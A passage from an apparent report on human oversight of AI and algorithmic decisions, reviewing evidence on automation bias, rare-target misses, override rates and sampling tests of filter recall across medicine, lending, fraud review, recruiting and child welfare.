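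### A system that fails while people are using it

Software can also deteriorate after people have learned to trust it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians notice when this happens. According to governance writer Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

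Participants scored 58%, so they were clearly not copying a machine that was wrong every time. The final stage also deliberately mismatched what they heard and what they saw, which may have made the task harder with or without the AI. More worryingly, only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. A firm that relies on its reviewers to report problems could have a broken filter for some time, even if those reviewers reject many of its individual errors.

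### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers also miss things when no one is advising them, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that the miss rate in a mock baggage-screening task quadrupled when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary work than in the later session.

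It would be natural to blame tired eyes, but most of the effect seems to come from a change in how much evidence people demand. Signal detection theory separates the two. From the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*, it calculates

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and the criterion measures how reluctant they are to call something a target. A reviewer who catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a criterion of zero. If she becomes more reluctant, with a criterion of 0.76, she misses 30% of targets instead of 10%, and her false alarms fall to 2%. Her sensitivity hasn't changed.

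In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80), while their sensitivity barely changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the larger studies also found an effect.

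Some of this reluctance is sensible. If *p* is the share of items that are relevant, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should call an item relevant when

P(evidence | relevant) / P(evidence | harmless) > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 when half the items are relevant and 99 when 1% are. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 even when only 1% are relevant, and the reviewer should be as ready to call an item relevant as she would be if half of them were. A reviewer who adjusts only for rarity will be too reluctant to do so in any job where misses are worse than false alarms.

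A filter helps by raising the share of relevant items the expert sees, to 4.3% in the earlier example of a million messages. Yet most of the rare-target experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected used rates of 2% to 5%, so relevant items in a typical review queue are still rare enough for people to miss many of them. But these experiments tested image searches, and an analyst who reads a file for half an hour may behave differently from someone glancing at a suitcase.

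Psychologists have had trouble reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering, splitting the image in two, and showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at. Results on having two people search are mixed.

One group of researchers tried planting extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays that contained a T, and revealing it after each answer, helped the students find more of the real ones without noticeably increasing false alarms. Further experiments suggested that planting worked by making targets seem more common. But when people searched for two different letters, the benefit went mainly to the letter planted more often.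 A bank that plants examples of last year's fraud may therefore do little to help reviewers catch a new kind. Reviewers also spend time on the invented cases, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Berger and colleagues found feedback promising for working with AI, but in the rare-target experiments, telling people the result after every item made them more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "correct, nothing there" leads people to expect no target. Planted targets with feedback partly avoid this because they give reviewers some hits to learn from.

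### Training, explanations and confidence scores

Training is the most common remedy for automation bias, but the trials provide little evidence of how much it helps. The physicians in the 2025 trial had all taken the 20-hour course, so the result shows that such a course does not remove the bias, but not how much worse untrained physicians would have done. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also enrolled only trained physicians, 60 of them, so it cannot isolate the benefit of training either. Long experience reading mammograms did help radiologists, but a firm can't provide that experience in a 20-hour course.

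The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* links them to a larger improvement over people alone, but does not report that they help teams beat the better of the person or the AI alone. Perhaps a generative model's explanations are more useful than the highlighted pixels or words of older systems, or perhaps the studies that included explanations differed in other ways. The evidence is too weak to assume that reviewers will catch errors if they are shown an explanation.

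Confidence scores also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a more elaborate version did better in a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation. The rating, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light, averaged the judgements of three other language models.

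Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best direct evidence for any of the common remedies, although it covers both cues together and the true benefit could be small. The benefit also depends on the other models recognising the error. The researchers had inserted these errors, and a second model may detect an inserted error more easily than one it would have made too. Language models often make the same errors, so some real mistakes would probably get a green light. A physician who had learned to rely on the light might then check less than before, though the trial did not test this.

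In the X-ray experiment, physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong, including when they had followed bad advice. A firm could ask reviewers how sure they are and send the cases they doubt to a second person, though nobody in these trials tried this.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

If advice sways people, they could write down their own answer before seeing it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

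The physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

The software had a similar problem when the physician answered first, because it read that answer before giving its supposedly independent view. In a sample of cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A bank that wants an independent second opinion from software should hide the analyst's conclusion from it.

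Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI was usually right, so their trial favoured participants who followed it. The heart-sound study is a better test of whether judging first protects against bad advice, and it found no benefit. In the final stage, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first, according to Neely. The study had 48 physicians, so that gap may be partly chance. Still, neither trial gives firms reason to expect much from having experts judge first, which also takes longer.

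### Holding reviewers accountable

A named decision owner is supposed to take more care because they will answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported evidence for this in 2000. In simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, people who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, whichever group they were in, but they may have been more careful people anyway. A job title that makes someone formally responsible may therefore change little if they already feel responsible or never come to feel that way.

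In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding the students accountable removed the difference. Experiments, mostly on students, therefore give some support to holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. An officer held accountable for the size of the backlog, however, has a reason to approve things quickly.

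### Short trials and long jobs

Most of these experiments end before habits have time to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that only 51 dealt with how people change as they keep using the algorithm. Reviewers might come to trust the software too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to believe it, and a trial's average result doesn't show which of these happened. They may also lose the ability to work without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people, so that researchers can compare new and experienced users and measure how well people perform after the assistance ends.

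As a shortcut, researchers often give an expert AI advice on some cases and withhold it on others. But if the advice has already taught her what to look for, or made her careless, her unaided cases no longer show how she would have worked had she never received it.

Experiments also plant errors far more often than good software makes them. The advice was wrong in half the cases in Qazi's trials, 30% of the later mammograms and a quarter of the X-rays. If wrong recommendations are like other rare targets, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them when they turn up only once a week. Participants also knew they were being studied, and probably paid more attention than they would during routine work.

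More than half of the 274 trials were medical. A case in a medical experiment usually has an agreed diagnosis, while a bank's case on a suspicious customer may have no agreed answer. The medical trials are good evidence that trained experts can follow wrong advice, but a bank can't use them to estimate what share of its own filter's errors its analysts would catch.

### Whether the expert should have the last word

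One response is to stop asking experts for the final decision, an idea much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas nearly always did as well or better. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from 136 studies, in which the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and the experts were clearly ahead in only eight. A formula always gives the same answer when given the same facts, but people often don't. The archivist described earlier, for example, judged the same records twice and disagreed with himself.

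*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues report that the model alone had a median score of 92%, against 74% for physicians using conventional resources. Outside medicine, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* also found that people with AI were no more accurate than the AI alone, in studies where people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. The same was true in all the earlier studies it reviews. Critics say that when software is consistently better, a human reviewer adds "noise rather than signal", in the words of *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

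According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price concludes that regulators should test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts should check random samples of its work once it is in use. This would save experts a lot of time, but as with tests of filters on rare cases, the samples would have to be very large to catch rare mistakes.

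The main reply is that experts may have information that the software lacks. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The restaurateur's broken card machine is the same kind of fact, and an analyst can discover it with one phone call.

Most of these experiments gave the person and the software the same case, so they could not test whether experts help by finding information the software lacks. In Everett's trial, physicians pasted the written case into the AI. They could not examine the patient or call a relative, which removed one of the main advantages a physician has in a hospital. The results are a fair guide to how reviewers perform when they only reread what the software has read, but a much poorer guide to how they perform when they gather more information.

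People also tend to see exceptions where there are none. An analyst who is allowed to overrule the software because of something she learned on a phone call can also overrule it on a hunch, and the bank's records may look the same in both cases. The bank could ask her to name the fact the software lacked each time she overrides it. It could then compare how often the overrides based on such a fact turn out to be right with how often the others do.

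## Field studies of firms and agencies that use AI flags

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a Chinese small-business lender to study 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024. The lender requires officers to write down the reasons for each decision and anything they learned by talking to the applicant. These records offer a rough test of whether people improve on software when they have information the software lacks.

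### Loan officers who can overrule a model

The company's AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns a loan officer, who meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' decisions raised profit by 0.209% of the amount lent, but they made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The officers approved credit lines 27% larger than the AI recommended and earned 9% more profit, so part of the gain may come from lending more. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates and repaid just as reliably.

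Officers added more value when their notes mentioned the prospects of the business, support from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. These notes were associated with an improvement of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent, at least as much as the average gain. Officers did worse when the borrower came from their home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the busiest hours of the day. These are correlations, and loans that prompted a long note may have differed in other ways.

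In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on how their loans performed. Afterwards, what they learned from applicants became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm than before.

### Loans that nobody made

Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans, because Chinese privacy rules stop the company from keeping data on applicants it rejects. They argue that this does little harm to the study. Officers rarely reject an applicant whom the AI has approved, so nearly all the missing cases are ones that both rejected. That is a fair argument about what the officers add to the AI, but it doesn't show whether some of the applicants both rejected would have been good customers.

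Better record-keeping would not fully solve the problem, because a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 800, and 40 of those (5%) default. The lender's records would be the same whether 60 of the 200 rejected applicants would have defaulted, in which case the officers chose well, or only 10, in which case they did no better than chance.

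When two applicants have the same poor credit score and a loan officer approves only one, the officer has probably noticed something in that applicant's favour. The approved applicant's repayment record is therefore a poor guide to how the rejected applicant would have repaid, even though their scores match.

The lender can also check only one kind of override. If an officer approves someone the AI would have rejected, the lender eventually sees whether the borrower repays. But if she rejects someone the AI would have approved, the lender never learns whether that person would have repaid. Courts have a similar problem, since they can't observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a court date.

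A large US car lender assigned each application to a machine or a human underwriter at random, with equal probability, so neither received better applicants on average. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) analysed 140,000 of these applications and found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the underwriters' loans. But profit per loan can still look better for whichever side rejects more applicants, so a lender would also want to compare total profit.

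Human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse than the machine on riskier and more complex ones. This casts some doubt on the common policy of automating easy cases and giving people the hard ones. A loan can be hard because there is a lot of data to weigh, which suits a machine, or because important facts are missing, which a person may be able to find. The underwriters worked without the machine's advice, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have reviewed its decisions.

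### Giving lenders a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested review more directly. It studied 428 suppliers that sold to businesses on credit and subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that gave them a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. A random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures, though they could still lend more or less than it recommended.

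Suppliers with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more. But the improvement came only from private businesses with no public accounts and no presence on social media. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk. As in the Chinese results, people helped most when they had information the software could not get.

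When suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks and won more sales. Accepting those risks would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained to predict late payment, but a sales director might not see it that way. A firm therefore has to decide what a decision was supposed to achieve before it judges an override.

The experiment ran for a fairly short time, and Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.

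### Fraud analysts and explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study with the fraud-detection company Feedzai and three professional analysts who review purchases for a large online retailer. The retailer's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000, approves those below 500 and rejects those above 617, apart from some that special rules send to review. Analysts review the purchases in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

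The analysts judged past purchases that they had not seen before, so their decisions did not affect real customers. The researchers varied what appeared on the screen and used 500 purchases for each version. They counted the cost of a missed fraud as three times the purchase price and the cost of a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times the price.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per purchase | Passed to a senior colleague | Accuracy | Revenue lost to mistakes |
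|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 | 5.9% | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 | 2.2% | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation (three methods) | 58 to 67 | 2.6% to 3.2% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 9.7% to 11.6% |
| Details, score and irrelevant "explanation" | 62 | 1.6% | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but the change in lost revenue was small enough to be due to chance. They blocked fewer honest customers but still caught only about half of the fraud, and missing fraud is more expensive than blocking an honest customer. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the score's value.

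The explanations listed the six facts that most affected the score. They slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and a list of irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp, did about as well. All the analysts saw the purchases alone first, then with scores, and then with explanations, so practice may explain some of the time the score appeared to save.

An earlier study with the same analysts had concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, and it counted a missed fraud the same as a blocked sale. A firm that tests software on a convenient mix of cases could easily make the same mistake.

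Explanations have done better in lending. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang) reports an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where staff made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) uses another loan experiment to examine when people should disagree with an algorithm. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing the reasons behind a recommendation did not make loan staff disagree much more often, but made their disagreements more useful. They did best when they overruled the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, and worse when they disagreed too much.

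An explanation may help when it gives a reviewer something to check. Loan staff could compare the algorithm's reasons with each other and with the rest of the file. The fraud analysts told the researchers they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted facts compared with past decisions.

### Recruiters who judge an AI's interviews

In all these cases the software made a recommendation, but AI can also collect the evidence and leave the judgement entirely to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, a recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to offer the job.

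Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants whom the AI interviewed and 8.70% of those whom people interviewed. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month, so the extra offers did not simply go to people who soon left. Jabarian and Henkel report in the 2026 version of their paper that the AI group's hires were no less productive.

The likely reason is that the AI covered more of the required topics and gave recruiters more relevant answers. But recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had not taken part in. So some of the difference could come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI.

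Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

### Call workers who received the wrong scores

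Public agencies provide better evidence about whether reviewers catch errors, partly because one agency made a mistake and let researchers study it. Workers at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's official records. If the predicted risk that a child would enter foster care was high enough, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

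For a time, a technical fault put wrong values, often zeros, in some of those records, so some families got the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and analysed workers' decisions on 11,802 calls.

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These choices were sensible, since social workers who visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

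They were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. Some of those families probably deserved a visit because of what the caller had said, so the 57% is not an error rate. Still, the false flags influenced them much more than one would hope.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still look up the correct information in the original records. The workers evidently did not discover the fault by correcting individual scores, but the researchers suggest they might have if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment also failed to report that their system had got worse.

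### A trial that used hospital records

A child welfare agency that closes a report without a visit may never learn whether the child came to harm. Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

A trial in a large Colorado county ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to use the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

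Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child. On its own, that result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The share of children with the most extreme values on that index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

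Surprisingly, the tool helped by changing which families teams chose to investigate among those with similar scores. Teams with access to the scores did not carry out more investigations overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that a quick summary of the family's past let teams give more attention to the new allegation and to what had changed at home.

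Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model this comparison because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself. The main result needs to be replicated in another county, but it is the best evidence so far that reviewers using a score can improve real outcomes.

### Why override rates say so little

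The Colorado agency's tool would have looked useless if the agency had judged it by how often teams followed it. Many firms still track the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because it is one of the few figures they can get without waiting for outcomes.

Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 20. Ines's software makes 20 mistakes, and she corrects all of them. Paul's software makes 100, and he overrides 20 recommendations more or less at random, so he corrects about 2 mistakes and turns about 18 right answers into wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 2%, but Ines finishes with no errors and Paul with about 116.

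errors after review = software's errors − errors corrected + errors introduced

The override rate counts both the errors corrected and the errors introduced, but the value of expert review depends on the difference between them. A firm can tell the two apart only if it knows the right answer for at least a sample of cases.

A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Both can happen at once, as in Lijo's model, where reviewers check a source less when it is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a similar model in which a better system can lead to worse decisions once a person is involved. But people don't always put in less effort when software helps them. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports a randomised trial at a bank where credit committee members worked harder when they expected to receive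 a credit score, and lending became more profitable.

A high override rate does not necessarily show careful review either. Many American judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research and found that judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on their decisions. There is little evidence on when the overrides help. A judge may override a score after noticing real remorse that the data lacks, or because of tiredness.

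An average override rate can also hide unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. A firm should look at who benefits from its reviewers' overrides as well as how many there are. A sudden change in the rate is still a useful warning, and control charts, covered in the next section, can help a firm spot one.

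### Tools that people stop using

Some tools have little effect because people stop using them. In the TRICORDER trial, British general practices received a stethoscope with AI software to help detect heart disease. Many practices stopped using it, and the main result was that practices given the device did not find significantly more heart failure than practices without it.

That result shows what happens when an organization gives the tool to its staff, which is what a buyer should want to know. It is a much weaker test of the software's accuracy. Looking only at patients whom doctors examined with the device could be misleading, because doctors may have used it mostly on patients they already suspected of having heart trouble. Grimon and Mills avoided the same problem by comparing all the families whose scores were available with all those whose scores were not, whether or not the team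 looked at the scores.

Surveys in which firms describe their own oversight can't fill this gap. The manager who answers probably knows that company policy requires a person to approve every decision, but may not know how long that person spends on it or how often, if ever, they change the outcome. Reviewers' accounts of their own work can also be unreliable. About 60% of the recruiters in the interview experiment expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, yet most of them gave higher scores to the applicants it interviewed. The fraud analysts said that explanations made them surer of their decisions, but they passed just as many purchases to a senior colleague as they did without them.

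### How the workplace compares with the laboratory

The field studies support the laboratory finding that trained people often follow wrong advice. But they give more reason for hope about people who have their own sources of information, which most participants in those experiments lacked. The Allegheny workers could hear the caller and check the records, and among families who should have been marked as mandatory, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. The gains from talking to borrowers and from knowing obscure business customers also suggest that having other information helps.

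Explanations helped loan staff but slowed down fraud analysts, so there is no general rule about them. Where people had no obvious advantage in information, as with the complex car loans, the machine did better alone, much as Meehl would have predicted.

None of these studies followed compliance officers or lawyers. Only the Allegheny study shows how experienced staff respond to a real fault in software they use every day, but its call workers had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired since then, who never had to work from the records alone, would catch the same mistakes.

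## How limits on errors and losses are set and checked

The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores without discovering the fault behind them. A firm that wants to find such a fault has to decide in advance which results would count as a problem, and then look for them. It can set three kinds of limit:

- A tolerance limit is the worst error rate or loss that the firm has decided to accept. For example, a bank may decide that its filter can miss up to 20% of relevant messages.
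- A control limit is a statistical bound on normal variation. If an insurer's adjusters usually override 8% of the software's recommendations, the insurer might investigate any week in which they override fewer than 4%.
- An authority limit is the size or type of decision above which a person or system may not act alone. A lender might let software approve loans of up to $10,000 and an underwriter loans of up to $250,000, and send larger ones to a committee.

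A system can meet one of these limits and break another. A filter that misses a steady 30% of relevant messages each month stays within its control limits but exceeds the bank's 20% tolerance. An authority limit caps the loss from each decision but not the total. Software that may pay insurance claims of up to $1,000 can pay a thousand false claims of $900, and fraudsters who learn the limit will keep their claims below it.

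### From losses to a tolerance

The bank in the earlier examples loses $30,000 on each relevant message it misses. If its directors will accept losses of $6 million a year from messages the filter fails to flag, the filter can miss up to 200 relevant messages a year. If the bank expects about 1,000 relevant messages a year, it needs a filter with at least 80% recall. It also needs a separate allowance for relevant messages that its experts wrongly dismiss.

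The hard part is finding the $30,000. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* explains that a bank can work out the cost of a false alarm from the time analysts spend on it, but that there is no price list of fines for missing a launderer. It suggests working backwards from the threshold the bank already uses:

implied cost of a miss = cost of a false alarm × (extra false alarms / extra relevant items found)

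If lowering the threshold slightly would add 200 false alarms at $30 each and find one more relevant payment, a bank that is happy with its current threshold is implicitly treating a missed payment as costing about $6,000. Directors who think that figure is far too low have reason to lower the threshold. This way of estimating the cost assumes that the current threshold is about right, as Deloitte acknowledges. A bank that set its threshold high because it had few staff would get a low figure, which it could then use to defend the threshold.

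Firms that accept some errors in return for speed can use a simpler calculation from Lijo. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and each missed error takes 600 minutes to correct, the tool saves time overall as long as it adds fewer than three such errors per 100 tasks. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting worked on a task that the model handled badly. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without it, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 here would save time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

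A bank may also want stronger evidence to close a case than to escalate it. Suppose a full investigation costs $540 and saves an average of $27,000 if the customer is laundering money. Escalating then saves money on average whenever the chance of laundering is above 2%, so an analyst who is 95% sure that a customer is innocent should still escalate. An investigator will also probably correct a mistaken escalation, whereas a closed case may never get a second look. This reasoning applies only to decisions to investigate further. It would not justify freezing the account of a customer who is 95% likely to be innocent.

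### Sampling what the filter discarded

To find out whether its filter reaches 80% recall, the bank needs an expert to read a random sample of the unflagged messages. Lawyers call this an elusion test.

In the earlier example, the filter flagged 900 relevant messages and left 979,120 messages unflagged. Suppose an expert reads 3,000 of the unflagged messages and finds nothing relevant. If the true elusion rate is *e*, the chance of finding nothing relevant in a sample of *n* messages is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. This is the source of the 3/*n* limit used earlier, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the elusion rate is no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

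0.1% of 979,120 messages is about 979, so the filter may have missed more relevant messages than the 900 it found. Its recall could be as low as 900 / (900 + 979), or 48%.

For 80% recall, the filter can miss at most 225 messages, since 900 is 80% of 1,125. That is 0.023% of the unflagged messages, so the bank needs to check a sample of about 13,000 of them and find no misses.

| Unflagged messages read, none relevant | Highest plausible elusion rate | Relevant messages missed, at most | Lowest plausible recall |
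|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 979 | 48% |
| 13,000 | 0.023% | 226 | 80% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 90% |

A good filter will often fail such a strict test. The filter in the example missed 100 relevant messages, so its true recall was 90%. A random sample of 13,000 of its unflagged messages would contain 1.3 relevant ones on average, and would contain none only about a quarter of the time. The bank could instead read a random sample of about 74,000 unflagged messages and allow up to ten relevant ones, which would still demonstrate 80% recall. This filter would pass that test about six times in seven, but the reading would take more than 1,200 hours at a minute per message.

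The expert who reads the sample can also miss relevant messages. If she recognises only 70% of them and finds none in a sample of 3,000, the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.14%, and recall could be as low as 39%.

Sampling requires checking far fewer cases when errors don't have to be so rare. In Lijo's test with financial briefs, checking a brief was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of them contained an error. A sample of about 67 briefs without an error is enough to show that the rate is lower than that. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the briefs, had made no errors of its own in 140 of them, so at those stakes a firm could have skipped the review.

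### Misses that an elusion test cannot find

As in the Redgrave study, an elusion test can't detect relevant items that a reviewer read and rejected. ACEDS shows how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit involving five million documents:

| | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
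| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| No one read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A legal team that samples only the unread documents calculates recall as 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. If it samples all three groups, it gets 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

The reviewers in this example made unusually many errors, wrongly rejecting 300,000 documents. But ACEDS also cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran and colleagues, based on a real review, in which several estimates from elusion tests were 16 to 36 percentage points too high. US judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all three groups. The article's arithmetic is sound, though its author has advised plaintiffs in both lawsuits, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests.

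Some items never reach the filter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank alleges that for five years the bank let people who were not its customers send money through Western Union at its branches, without passing those transfers to its monitoring software. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. A sample of the software's unflagged transactions would not have included any of those non-customer transfers.

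Finding such a gap requires comparing the data with the original records. In *Risks and Controls for AML Monitoring Systems*, the consultant Jaundoo (2018) advises banks to check that the number and total value of transactions in the monitoring system match those in the systems that supply it. Lawyers can similarly sample the emails that their search terms excluded.

### Testing just below the threshold

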